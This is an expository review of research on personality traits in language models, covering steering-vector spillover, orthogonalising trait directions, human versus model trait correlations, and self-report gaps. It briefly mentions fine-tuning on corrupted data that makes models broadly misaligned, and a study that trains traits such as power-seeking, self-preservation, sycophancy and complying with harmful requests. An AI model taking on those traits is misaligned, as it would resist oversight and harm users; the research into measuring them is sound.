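*Context Awareness* found a similar effect with the eleven characters from Maiya and colleagues. It trained each one further on corrupted data that tends to make models broadly misaligned. On Qwen 2.5 7B, all eleven, including the humorous, poetic and mathematical characters, gave fewer critically misaligned answers than the model without character training. Testing only the loving character might have led researchers to attribute the protection to that trait in particular.

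A control is still an imperfect baseline, because telling a model to hold five traits steady is itself an instruction about character and may produce a blander assistant than the original. *Persona Cartography* also looked for drift in the weights and found a direction that cleanly separated the original model from all ten adapters. This is weak evidence, because such a direction exists for almost any set of ten adapters. For example, if the original is at (0, 0) and two adapters are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), both adapters are the same distance from the original along the diagonal, even though they have nothing in common. *Persona Cartography* also tried to improve the adapters by shifting them along the direction it had found, but the adapters then lost the traits they were meant to express.

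### Four factors found without the Big Five

Models may differ mainly in ways that the Big Five don't capture. To look for these differences, the team generated 2,500 conversations of 15 turns between Llama and a simulated user, combining 25 user types with 100 scenarios. At the end of each conversation, Llama answered 72 two-option questions, a format that prevents a model from agreeing with every statement.

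Factor analysis of the answers gave four factors, which the team named tone, initiative, didacticism (how much the assistant teaches) and epistemic caution (how carefully it treats uncertain claims). Answers to the questions within each factor were fairly consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.72 to 0.87, where 1 means perfect consistency. The factors only partly replicated when the team used other models or had Qwen 2.5 7B answer the questionnaire about the conversations instead.

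The choice of material also affects which factors appear. The Qwen project analysed 134 adapters trained on human trait adjectives, and its five factors roughly resembled the Big Five. The four factors from Llama may likewise depend partly on the 72 questions.

The team then trained adapters to raise and lower initiative, the factor that explained the most variation. The raising adapter worked, but the lowering one was weaker and less specific. Both adapters reduced epistemic caution, which again looks more like drift than a link between initiative and caution.

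## Steering one Big Five trait, and whether orthogonal directions stop the spillover

Training an adapter changes millions of weights at once, so when an edit for extraversion also makes a model more agreeable, it's hard to say what caused the second change. Activation steering makes the cause easier to test, because the researcher adds a known multiple of one trait direction to the model's activations and can compare that direction with those of the other traits. If spillover happens because the directions overlap, removing the overlap should stop it.

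### A push of 4 along one direction

Suppose two trait directions, a and b, each have length 1 and are 60° apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.5. We can write them as a = (1, 0) and b = (0.5, 0.87). Adding 4a moves the activations by (4, 0). The part of that movement along b is 4 × 0.5 = 2, so from the geometry alone, we would expect the edit to push trait B half as hard as trait A. If the directions were orthogonal, we would expect no push on trait B.

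Löwdin's symmetric correction makes a set of directions orthogonal while turning them as little as possible. It starts from the Gram matrix G, the table of cosines between the directions, and multiplies the directions by G^(−1/2). Here G has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, and the result is:

a′ = 1.115a − 0.299b = (0.97, −0.26)

b′ = 1.115b − 0.299a = (0.26, 0.97)

Each direction has turned 15° away from the other, and a push of 4 along a′ now makes no progress along b′.

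A push of 4 along a′ still moves the activations about 1 along b, because a′ and b have a cosine of 0.26. The correction has removed only half of the overlap with b, the original direction for trait B. If later layers still respond to b, we should expect the spillover only to halve. A one-sided correction, which subtracts 0.5b from a and rescales, would remove all of the overlap. It gives (0.87, −0.5), which is orthogonal to b, but the edit gets weaker because a push of 4 then moves the activations only about 3.5 along a.

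### Six treatments of the five directions

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, ran the test on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral's Ministral 8B Instruct, using the steering method from Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), *Activation-Space Personality Steering*. For each trait, the method calculates the difference in mean activations between 5,000 high-trait and 5,000 low-trait answers from the BIG5-CHAT dataset at every layer, then combines the layers in a weighted average. It steers at two layers, one chosen in advance for the trait and one chosen for each prompt. The resulting directions overlapped a good deal. The cosine was 0.68 between openness and extraversion and −0.48 between openness and neuroticism, though conscientiousness and extraversion were almost orthogonal at 0.04.

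Bhandari and colleagues compared the untreated directions with directions adjusted in five ways. Two methods, a form of whitening and Löwdin's correction, adjusted all five directions together and removed every overlap between them. A greedy method adjusted the directions one at a time, subtracting each one's overlap with those already adjusted. The last two methods changed only pairs whose cosine was above 0.5 in absolute value, with one removing all of the overlap and the other removing half.

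For each treatment, the team steered each trait up and down by the same amount and asked the model personality questions in interview form. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 5 on all five traits. In the table, the first number in each cell is the target trait's high score minus its low score, and the second is the largest such difference in any other trait. "Orthogonal" means Löwdin's correction.

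| Trait steered | Llama, original | Llama, orthogonal | Ministral, original | Ministral, orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1; neuroticism −3.5 | 2.9; neuroticism −3.0 | 3.3; agreeableness 3.3 | 3.1; agreeableness 2.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9; neuroticism −2.9 | 2.9; agreeableness 2.6 | 2.2; neuroticism −2.0 | 2.4; agreeableness 2.0 |
| Extraversion | 3.0; neuroticism −3.1 | 3.0; neuroticism −2.5 | 3.1; agreeableness 3.3 | 3.3; agreeableness 3.0 |
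| Agreeableness | 3.3; conscientiousness 2.8 | 3.7; neuroticism −3.1 | 2.7; neuroticism −3.3 | 2.8; neuroticism −2.3 |
| Neuroticism | 3.1; agreeableness −3.1 | 3.2; agreeableness −3.1 | 0.7; extraversion −1.2 | −0.1; extraversion −1.1 |

Steering Llama's openness changed its neuroticism more than its openness, even when the trait directions were orthogonal. Making the directions orthogonal reduced the largest spillover, averaged over the five traits, from 3.1 to 2.9 on Llama and from 2.6 to 2.2 on Ministral.

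Unsteered Ministral already scored 1.0 on neuroticism, the lowest possible score, so downward steering could not reduce it, and upward steering barely raised it. The orthogonal neuroticism direction still lowered extraversion by 1.1 and conscientiousness by 0.9.

Bhandari and colleagues judged that the greedy treatment destroyed the meaning of the directions, and steering "up" on Llama's conscientiousness did lower it by 3.0. But the treatment deserves a closer look, because at least one treated vector pointed exactly opposite to its original, and a reversed sign is easy to fix. Apart from the sign, the conscientiousness edit was unusually narrow. It moved extraversion by 2.3, but openness, agreeableness and neuroticism by only about 0.2 or less. With Löwdin's correction, those three had moved by 1.4, 2.6 and −2.0. The greedy method removes overlap with some of the original directions, which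 may be why it did better here. On Ministral, though, the spillover from conscientiousness was about as large as with Löwdin's correction.

Fluency fell with all the treatments. For openness on Llama, the fluency scores for upward and downward steering were 5.0 and 3.8 with the original directions, and about 4.4 and 2.8 with the orthogonal ones. Extraversion lost the most, falling from 4.9 and 4.3 to 3.8 and 3.6. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the shared part of the directions helps the model write fluently. The evidence for this is weak, because openness lost just as much fluency under the two mild treatments, which left cosines of about 0.5 between the directions. The scores for the original directions also come from the 2025 paper, so differences between the two sets of tests may explain some of the gap.

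### How much the test can show

Scores on a 1 to 5 scale can change by at most 4, so a change of −3.5 is close to the limit. The 2025 method uses the highest steering strength that doesn't reduce fluency too much. If a push of 1 along the neuroticism direction already takes the score to the bottom of the scale, a push of 2 gives the same score, and halving the overlap will seem to do nothing. Repeating the test at lower strengths would show whether this happened.

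The samples also seem small. The scores move in steps of a tenth, a ninth or an eighth, which matches the 10, 9 or 8 questions per trait in the Big Five Inventory, so each figure probably averages ten answers or fewer in each direction. Whitening and Löwdin's correction left the directions equally orthogonal and equally close to the originals, yet their results on Llama differed by up to 0.25, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The openness figure needs extra caution because *Activation-Space Personality Steering* reported a change of only 1.2 on the same model with the same method, while its results for the other four traits agree with the later ones to within 0.1.

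The order of steps in the 2025 method may be a flaw. Before steering, the method projects each of the five trait directions onto the few principal components that account for over 95% of the variation among them. On Llama, three components are enough, but a three-dimensional space has room for only three orthogonal directions. If the projection came after the directions were made orthogonal and kept three components, the five vectors used for steering overlapped again, and the experiment did not test whether fully orthogonal directions stop the spillover.

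The experiment shows that this correction, applied to these directions at high strength, leaves most of the spillover in place. It is weaker evidence for the broader claim that no geometric correction could work.

### Effective rank and the case for independence

Other researchers report that trait directions hardly overlap to begin with. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design*, presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, measured this with effective rank, an estimate of how many distinct directions a set contains. Principal component analysis divides the set's variation among orthogonal components. If component i has a share pᵢ, then:

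effective rank = e^(−sum of pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Five orthogonal directions of equal length have shares of 0.2 each, so their effective rank is 5, or 100% of the maximum. Five identical directions have an effective rank of 1, or 20%. The directions a and b from the earlier example have shares of 0.75 and 0.25, so their effective rank is 1.75 out of 2, or 88%.

Across three model families, directions for the Big Five and the Myers-Briggs types reached 97 to 99%, while an ad hoc collection of traits reached 85%. The workshop paper attributes the difference mainly to the design of the frameworks. Psychologists built the Big Five to be fairly distinct, whereas an ad hoc list may well include near-synonyms.

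However, effective rank can be high even when directions overlap substantially. Some researchers calculate the shares from singular values, the square roots of the variances, which gives a and b an effective rank of 96% with a cosine of 0.5. The cosines in *Activation-Space Personality Steering* give an effective rank of 73% when the shares come from variances and 92% when they come from singular values. By either calculation, those directions overlap more than the workshop paper's. Both sets represent the Big Five, so the choice of framework can't be the only thing that affects overlap.

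Averaging cosines can also understate overlap, because positive and negative values cancel. The ten cosines behind the Bhandari experiments average 0.01 with their signs and 0.39 as absolute values. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports a mean cosine of about 0.09 between Big Five directions on Llama 3.1 8B, which may understate the overlap if that average keeps the signs.

In the workshop paper, removing the remaining overlap with the greedy method (Gram–Schmidt) hardly changed behaviour. This is unsurprising for the Big Five, whose directions were already almost orthogonal and so barely moved. The result is more informative for the ad hoc set, which had more overlap to remove.

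### PERSONA and a test on one pair

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe their trait directions as approximately orthogonal and combine them by addition. They used Anthropic's automated recipe on Qwen 2.5 7B to build separate directions for the two ends of each Big Five trait, such as "outgoing" and "solitary". Opposite ends had strongly negative cosines, as hoped, but some directions from different traits overlapped more than any in the Bhandari experiments. Calm and dependable had a cosine of 0.75, and calm and careless had one of −0.71.

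The main evidence for independence comes from one pair of directions. Feng and colleagues held the outgoing direction at a fixed strength and varied the compassionate one. Each unit of compassion raised agreeableness by about 5.3 points out of 100 and extraversion by 0.6. But the model already scored about 91 for agreeableness, so the edit had little room to raise it. A pair with more room to change and a larger overlap would be a harder test.

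They ran one such test with the nervous and careless directions, which had a cosine of 0.60. Steering toward nervousness at strength 2 raised nervousness from 13 to 97 and carelessness from 3 to 18, so the spillover was 18% of the main effect. Much more would be expected from the overlap. If the two vectors are about equally long, this edit pushes the activations 1.2 units along the careless direction, and a 1-unit push with the careless vector itself raises carelessness to 84. The rest of the nervous vector must have kept carelessness down, perhaps because anxious answers also show concern for details. The Bhandari experiments showed the opposite mismatch, with spillover persisting after the overlap was gone.

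Feng and colleagues argue that this spillover does not harm their method because it is predictable. When they added the inventive and nervous directions together, carelessness rose by the sum of the increases each direction caused alone. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one combination at one strength, and the effects of mixing adapters in the Qwen project were much less additive.

### Data, layers and extraction

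Frising and Balcells come closest to finding separate directions. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. They then recorded the model's activations as it answered other questions in line with each character's self-description, and used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted each trait score. These directions had little overlap.

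With identical data, two traits can look entangled when their directions come from difference of means and independent when they come from regression. Suppose one number in the activations tracks a character's openness and another tracks extraversion, both on the same scale, and the two traits correlate at 0.5 across the characters. The more open characters are also more extraverted on average, so difference of means gives a direction proportional to (1, 0.5) for openness and (0.5, 1) for extraversion, with a cosine of 0.8. Regression on the individual characters gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0, because the second number doesn't help predict openness once the first is known.

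Frising and Balcells first averaged the activations of all characters with the same score, which complicates this result. Ten questions on a five-point scale allow at most 41 different scores, while each activation contains 8,192 numbers, so countless directions fit the averaged data perfectly. The low overlap may depend partly on which of these directions the algorithm returned.

The directions in *Frising and Balcells* also detected the model's traits better than they steered it. When the model had to pick five of ten statements to describe itself, steering along the extraversion direction shifted its choices from introverted to extraverted ones. A character description in the prompt eliminated this effect, and open-ended answers barely changed. *Frising and Balcells* did not report how steering extraversion affected the other four traits, so the results support separate directions but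 don't show that steering one trait leaves the others unchanged. *The Steerable Self* likewise found that, in small Llama models, directions from trait detectors steered the Big Five less consistently than adding activations did.

The effect of steering also depends on the layer. In *PERSONA*, the careless direction at strength 1 raised carelessness to 84 at layer 20, but only to about 16 at layer 15 and 18 at layer 25. Averaging over layers, as in the Bhandari experiments, may produce a direction that isn't ideal for any one layer.

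The source of the contrasting answers is probably just as important. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracted directions for the same traits while the model played different personas, and found that the directions changed with the persona. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, extracted directions from role-played characters and found that even directions for different functions shared a component. They also tried to rebuild the direction for a pair of functions, such as intuition plus logical thinking, from two single-function directions. On Llama 3.1 8B, using the directions for the two functions in the pair left an average of 0.38 of the original direction's length unaccounted for. Using two unrelated functions left 0.77, compared with almost 1 for directions that had nothing in common with the original.

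These differences can explain much of the disagreement about the vectors. They matter less for behaviour, where the results disagree less. Only the Bhandari experiments scored all five traits after every edit. Those experiments and the workshop paper, which reports the most nearly independent directions, both found that removing overlap between directions has little effect on behaviour.

### How orthogonal directions can change the same answer

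Steering takes place partway through the network, and later layers can mix traits that were separate at the steered layer. Suppose the first number in an activation represents openness and the second represents calmness. Adding (4, 0) changes only openness at the steered layer. If a later layer adds half of the first number to the second, the change becomes (4, 2), so calmness shifts too even though the two directions were orthogonal. Real layers are also nonlinear, so spillover can depend on the strength of the edit. For example, a layer might add part of the first number to the second only when the first exceeds 3. A weak edit could then change openness alone, while a strong one would also change calmness.

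The judge also scores several traits from the same words. In a sample answer from *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, a model steered toward low openness responds to a question about painting styles with "I'm not very good at trying new things", and adds that it feels more comfortable with what is familiar. That answer is low in openness, but a reader could fairly call it anxious too. A low-conscientiousness answer about an essay starts with a plan to "wing it" and ends with a headache and a prediction of failure. A judge could reasonably score both answers higher for neuroticism.

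Judges' scoring habits can't explain all of the spillover, however. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) had a judge model score 67 behaviours in steered and unsteered answers. One pattern, running from elaborate answers to terse ones, accounted for about 64% of the variation in the effects of steering. In unsteered answers, the strongest pattern accounted for no more than 10% of the variation. If the patterns came only from the judge's tendency to give certain scores together, the two figures should have been closer.

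The text used to compute the directions also mixes traits. A writer asked for a closed-minded answer may make it timid or gloomy too, and that tone then becomes part of the direction. The model has also learned associations between traits from its original training text, where calm characters are often dependable. Even an orthogonal vector can start an answer in a certain manner, and the model will then continue it as such answers usually continue.

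### How well cosine predicts spillover

The strongest evidence that cosine similarity predicts spillover comes from steering single words. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built 32 directions from pairs of opposites such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. They steered the model's representation of a word along one direction and checked how the model rated that word on the other 31 scales. For example, pushing "piano" toward beautiful should make the model more likely to call it soft. The cosine between two directions strongly predicted both the sign and the size of the spillover. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* makes a similar prediction for human value directions.

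The Bhandari results seem to agree only in part. Assuming both papers used the same directions on Llama, the original cosines have a correlation of 0.94 with the spillover that remained after Löwdin's correction. But much of that correlation comes from neuroticism, which has negative cosines and negative effects with all the other traits. Scoring it in reverse, as emotional stability, reduces the correlation to 0.71. Cosine predicts the direction of spillover well, but its size less well. For example, conscientiousness and extraversion had a cosine of only 0.04, yet steering conscientiousness with the orthogonal directions lowered extraversion by 1.1.

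Ong and colleagues ran the largest test, steering Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They applied each direction at five strengths, within the range where the text stayed intact, and measured the effect on every behaviour. Between a third and a half of the pairs showed reliable spillover, typically 0.20 to 0.25 points on a 1 to 4 scale. Plain cosine similarity between directions explained at most 19% of the variation in these effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. For comparison, a correlation of 0.71 would explain about 50%. Cosine similarity with the refusal direction did not predict the effect on refusals.

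Part of the problem is that cosine similarity is symmetric, so it gives the same forecast whichever of two behaviours the developer steers. The actual effects often differ. On Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where steering each behaviour reliably changed the other, 18 to 26% had opposite signs like this, and no symmetric measure can predict both signs correctly. The asymmetry was milder for the Big Five. With orthogonal directions, steering Llama's openness changed neuroticism by −3.0, while steering neuroticism changed openness by −1.4.

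A better forecast has to track how steering at one layer changes later layers. Ong and colleagues learned this relationship from ordinary, unsteered text, then applied a detector for each behaviour to the predicted result. For the side effects their method flagged as important, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68 to 78% of cases. These predictions can help a developer decide what to test first, but roughly a quarter are wrong, so the developer still has to steer the model and score its answers.

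## Do models' trait correlations match those of people?

The Big Five traits correlate in people. Outgoing people, for example, tend to be calmer and more agreeable than reserved people. A model trained on human writing may have learned the same associations. If so, researchers might be able to predict spillover from human correlations.

Researchers have compared trait correlations in models and people in three ways. They have had models play many different people and checked whether the characters show the human correlations, given models questionnaires about themselves, and edited one trait to see which others change. A match on one comparison doesn't guarantee a match on another. For example, a model that plays characters with human-like correlations must have learned something about how traits go together in people, but this tells us little about the model's own traits.

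### The human pattern

The table shows the correlations for a 44-question form, from *Psychometric Evaluation of Chinese-Language 44-Item and 10-Item Big Five Personality Inventories*.

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.19 | | | |
| Extraversion | 0.41 | 0.27 | | |
| Agreeableness | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.31 | |
| Neuroticism | −0.13 | −0.41 | −0.49 | −0.42 |

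In people, the desirable traits correlate positively with each other and negatively with neuroticism. The size of the correlations depends on the questionnaire. Rescoring the same answers with a ten-question subset cut the average absolute correlation from 0.33 to 0.18, probably because shorter scales have more random error. The signs of the correlations are therefore a better standard for models than their exact sizes.

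Digman (1997) proposed two broader factors behind these correlations. Stability covers agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability (low neuroticism), and plasticity covers extraversion and openness. *The General Factor of Personality* (van der Linden, te Nijenhuis and Bakker, 2010) pooled 212 samples with 144,117 people and found support for both factors and for a general factor above them. People who score high on the general factor are sociable, kind, organised, calm and curious.

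Psychologists disagree about this hierarchy. *Higher-Order Factors of the Big Five Model of Personality* reanalysed Digman's 14 datasets, and in almost all of them the two-factor model fitted badly or gave impossible estimates. The estimated strength of the general factor also depends on the method. *The Overall Strength of the GFP* (2017) estimated how much of the variation in a combined Big Five score comes from this factor. For the van der Linden data, the estimate was about half whether the analysis allowed two or three intermediate factors. For another dataset, it was 40% with one of those choices and 7% with the other.

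The description of a high scorer is also complimentary, so the general factor might only measure how flatteringly people describe themselves. Van der Linden and colleagues argued against this by showing that the factor is related to supervisors' ratings of job performance. This is decent evidence, though people who are good at making an impression might also impress their supervisors. *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.86 between the general factor and trait emotional intelligence. But people usually rate themselves on both, so flattering self-descriptions could raise that correlation too.

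The post *when personality psychologists are high* (2019), on the psychology blog Replication Index, describes research that measured the same traits by several methods. It found that a general bias toward favourable ratings inflates correlations between traits, but some correlation remained across methods. This bias therefore probably explains only part of the human pattern.

### Playing 816 people

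In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can reproduce correlations between human traits. They gave each model one person's answers to 20 Big Five questions and had it predict that person's answers to nine other questionnaires, on subjects such as stress, anxiety and resilience. They repeated this for 816 people in China, then compared the correlations in the predictions with those in the people's real answers.

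Gemini 2.5 Flash reproduced the human pattern but exaggerated it. When the researchers plotted its correlations between the nine questionnaires' scales against the human ones, the points lay close to a line with a slope of 1.41. If that line passes through zero, a correlation of 0.40 in people becomes about 0.56 in Gemini's predictions, and −0.20 becomes −0.28. The characters Gemini played were therefore more consistent than real people. For example, its anxious characters were more reliably stressed. The slope can't apply to very strong correlations, since 0.80 would become 1.13 and a correlation can't exceed 1.

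Every model tested had a slope above 1. Gemini's slope was 1.42 for correlations between the Big Five and the other scales. Neither figure includes correlations among the Big Five, because the models received the Big Five answers as input.

Liu and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to noise in the human data. People misread questions and lose concentration, and random errors weaken correlations:

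observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Reliability averaged 0.75 for the human answers and 0.87 for the models' answers. At these levels, a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as about 0.38 in people and 0.44 in models, a ratio of 1.16. By this rough calculation, the difference in reliability explains less than half of the exaggeration. The researchers also selected 309 people who had taken more time over their answers, but correlations in this group were only 1.08 times as strong as in the full sample. Adding random noise to a model's predictions lowered the slope from 1.55 to 1.12, but noise would weaken the correlations regardless of why they were strong.

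Much of the rest may come from the task, since a model has to predict everything from the same 20 answers. If it predicts both stress and anxiety from neuroticism alone, its two predictions will correlate perfectly, even when the real scores correlate at only 0.60. The 20 answers contain nothing to identify a person who is stressed by a new job but isn't generally anxious.

Older language models had already learned much of the human pattern from text. *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (2022) compared the correlations between personality adjectives in DeBERTa with those in people's ratings. The correlations mostly had the same signs, and the model's were again larger. But only three of the Big Five appeared clearly, as versions of agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness.

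### How agreeing with everything creates correlations

Models' answers about themselves are much harder to interpret. Lin (2027) notes in *From Prompts to Constructs* that a model may agree that it is an extrovert and also agree that it is an introvert.

A tendency to agree with statements can create correlations between ratings even when the models' traits don't differ. Suppose two models are both average on neuroticism, but one tends to agree with any statement and the other tends to disagree. On a scale from 1 to 5, the first rates both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" as 4, and the second rates both as 2. The ratings of the two statements are then positively correlated across the models, although a worrier should agree with the first statement and disagree with the second.

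A tendency to agree or disagree with statements can also create correlations between traits. Suppose a researcher measures extraversion only with "I make friends easily" and conscientiousness only with "I finish what I start". A model that tends to agree scores 4 on both, and one that tends to disagree scores 2 on both. The traits correlate perfectly, even though neither model has more of either trait. Reversing half the statements on each scale would remove the correlation.

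Meyer and colleagues used opposite wordings to measure this bias in 56 models and 20,993 people. They described each rating as:

rating = 3 + k(trait − 3) + bias + noise

Here k is 1 for ordinary statements and −1 for reversed ones. Average ratings on ordinary and reversed statements correlate negatively if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively if respondents differ mainly in bias. If this correlation is r, bias accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the systematic differences. For neuroticism, r was −0.82 in people and 0.68 in models, so bias accounted for 9% of the systematic differences in people and 84% in models. Across the Big Five, its share was 9 to 16% in people and 81 to 90% in models.

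The questionnaire contained nearly equal numbers of ordinary and reversed statements, so most of this bias cancels in the final trait scores. The resulting scores are close to the midpoint and differ little between models, so they provide little evidence about how the traits correlate. Proprietary models were less biased than open ones, but even Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 gave noticeably different profiles on ordinary and reversed statements.

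Balanced wording doesn't stop a model from describing itself favorably. A model trained to sound pleasant will accept "I keep my cool" and reject "I worry about things", just as a calm person would. The dispute about the general factor in people therefore applies to models too. Lin warns that a model that endorses almost every desirable statement can produce a single general factor instead of five distinct traits. Factor analyses of models' answers often fail to recover the human structure, even when each scale looks internally consistent.

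The correlations can also change with the language of the test. *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?* (2024) gave GPT-3 a personality questionnaire in several languages. Agreeableness and extraversion correlated at 0.71 in Chinese and −0.26 in Japanese. GPT-3 is an old model, but the result shows that one model can have more than one pattern of correlations to compare with the human pattern.

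### An instrument built for language models

Perhaps the Big Five are the wrong traits to measure in models. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about things assistants do, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of 25 models answered every question 30 times. Factor analysis gave five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Like the four factors from Llama's conversations, they don't match the Big Five.

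The five factors were almost the same in both halves of the data, and each scale was very consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93. But a statistical model with only these five factors fitted the full set of answers poorly. On a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect, a strict version of the model scored 0.53 and a looser one 0.65. The instrument measures some stable groups of answers, but its factors don't account for how all the answers relate.

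Contreras found no reliable correlation between these factors and the Big Five after correcting for the number of comparisons. This is weaker evidence of independence than it sounds, because with 25 models and 25 comparisons, a correlation needs to be nearly 0.6 to remain significant after such a correction, and the largest was 0.53.

The more important test compared the models' self-ratings with their behavior. The 25 models answered each of 20 ordinary requests five times, and 151 people rated a sample of the answers on the same five factors. On average, self-ratings and human ratings correlated at only 0.09. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with only 25 models even that is compatible with no relation.

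Judge models agreed with people much better, with an average correlation of 0.51, but their ratings of verbosity followed word count far more closely than people's did (0.87 against 0.44). On responsiveness, the self-ratings correlated at 0.53 with the judges' scores and only 0.18 with people's. A researcher who checked the questionnaire only against judge models would have concluded that its responsiveness section worked.

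*The Personality Illusion* found a similar gap using the Big Five and a questionnaire on self-regulation (self-control and the pursuit of goals). It compared 12 models' self-ratings with their behaviour on tasks such as a card game that rewards and punishes risk. About 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, compared with the 5% expected by chance. But only 52% of those were in the same direction as in people, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For the largest Qwen model, the figure was 82%.

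### Why only an edit can show which traits move together

Correlations across models can come from how companies train them. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) tested nine models with multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. The five models trained as assistants averaged 78 out of 100 for agreeableness and 33 for extraversion, compared with 67 and 47 for the four without that training. Mixing the two groups lowers the correlation between agreeableness and extraversion, which is positive in people.

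One stage of assistant training raised Llama 2 7B's agreeableness by 23 points and lowered its extraversion by 23. The training data leaned toward agreeable and introverted text, so it could have changed each trait separately. The rise in agreeableness could also have helped lower extraversion. Comparing finished models can't distinguish these explanations, but editing only agreeableness can, as long as the examples used for the edit don't also differ in extraversion.

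*The Personality Illusion* tested an edit of this kind by prompting assistant models to play a character with strong self-regulation. With ordinary prompts, models that rated themselves higher on self-regulation also tended to rate themselves as more agreeable and more open. The researchers concluded that the character prompt lowered agreeableness and openness, which would mean that the spillover ran opposite to the correlations. Their analysis doesn't establish this. It used all six trait scores together to predict whether a profile came from the edited model, and found negative coefficients for agreeableness and openness. A trait can have a negative coefficient in such an analysis even if its average score didn't fall.

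Such a coefficient can be negative even when the trait rises. Suppose agreeableness equals conscientiousness in every unedited profile, and the edit raises conscientiousness from 3 to 5 but agreeableness only from 3 to 3.5. An unedited profile with a conscientiousness of 5 has an agreeableness of 5, so among profiles with the same conscientiousness, lower agreeableness is a sign of the edit. Measuring how much each trait's average score changes after the edit would avoid this problem.

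In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, prompting GPT-3.5 to be high or low on one trait produced trait correlations with the same signs as in people. Higher agreeableness went with less narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (cynical manipulation of others), and these correlations were stronger than in people. But telling a model to be agreeable is close to telling it to play an agreeable person, so the result may repeat what Liu and colleagues found about role-play. Steering or training provides a more independent test.

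A correlation of 0.31 between extraversion and agreeableness means that people one standard deviation more extraverted are, on average, 0.31 standard deviations more agreeable. If an edit for extraversion changed a model's agreeableness in about the same proportion, the two traits would be linked in the model as they are across people. That wouldn't show that the model has a human-like personality, since the edit's examples or the judge's scoring habits could also produce the link. Even in people, the correlation doesn't imply that making someone more extraverted would make them more agreeable.

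A mismatch would mean that something else shapes the spillover, such as assistant training or the editing method, and that tables of human trait correlations could mislead a developer. The extraversion edits described so far include both a match and a mismatch. Steering Ministral toward extraversion raised its agreeableness, as the human correlation would suggest. But the Qwen adapters moved extraversion and neuroticism in the same direction, while in people the two correlate negatively. Finding out how often human correlations predict the direction of spillover would take an experiment that edits many traits in turn, because a handful of pairs is too few.

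## Training 24 traits one at a time and scoring all the others

In 2026, Hunter and colleagues raised 24 traits one at a time in three models and, after each edit, scored the edited model on all 24. Their results show how far a typical edit spreads to other traits and how predictable that spread is.

### The traits, the models and the edits

Only two of the 24 traits, agreeableness and neuroticism, belong to the Big Five. The others come from elsewhere in psychology and from AI safety.

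| Kind of trait | Traits |
|---|---|
| Consideration for others | agreeableness, cooperation, caring about the user, caring about animals, honesty and humility |
| Hostility and self-interest | spitefulness, punitiveness, narcissism, power-seeking, acquiring resources, self-preservation, complying with harmful requests |
| Self-description and manner | claiming sentience, claiming superintelligence, sycophancy, certainty, neuroticism, taste for risk |
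| Ethics and judgement | duty-based ethics, utilitarian ethics, virtue ethics, following procedure, weighing expected value, caring about aesthetics |

The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (trained on text but not as an assistant) and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The team raised each trait in up to four ways: with a system prompt, with eight examples placed before the question, by fine-tuning an adapter on 50 answers, and by reinforcement learning with the judge's score as the reward. They didn't use every method on every model (a base model has no system prompt, for example), which left 240 edits. For seven traits, the team also fine-tuned each model to show less of the trait.

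Each trait had its own scoring guide for the judge and its own set of at least 100 test questions. Some questions can measure several traits at once. For example, if a user asks whether to report a colleague for padding expenses, a harsh answer could score high on both punitiveness and duty-based ethics. To limit this overlap, the team scored its example answers on the other traits and removed any question whose high and low answers differed too much on more than one unintended trait. A model then rewrote the removed questions, and the team kept the versions that overlapped least with other traits. Questions that overlapped with only one unintended trait could stay, so some overlap probably remains.

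Twenty-four of the 240 edits did not raise their target trait by even a small amount, and the team left them out of the analysis. Fine-tuning on 50 answers did not raise neuroticism in any of the three models. It raised agreeableness only in the base model, probably because the two assistants already gave agreeable answers. The fine-tuning results therefore provide little evidence about the two Big Five traits in the set.

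### Computing a spillover score

The judge scores each answer from 0 to 100. Near the ends of that scale, small differences can be important. If a model's compliance with harmful requests rises from 1 to 6, it has changed more than a model whose certainty rises from 50 to 55. The team therefore converted each score s to a logit, which stretches the ends of the scale:

L(s) = ln(q / (1 − q)), where q = (s + 0.5) / 101

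A score of 50 gives q = 0.5 and a logit of 0. A score of 80 gives q = 0.797 and a logit of 1.37, so moving an answer's score from 50 to 80 raises its logit by 1.37.

The next step is to average the logits over all the test questions for trait B, before and after an edit for trait A. The spillover from A onto B is the difference, divided by the spread of B:

S(A → B) = (mean logit of B after the edit − mean logit of B before it) / σ

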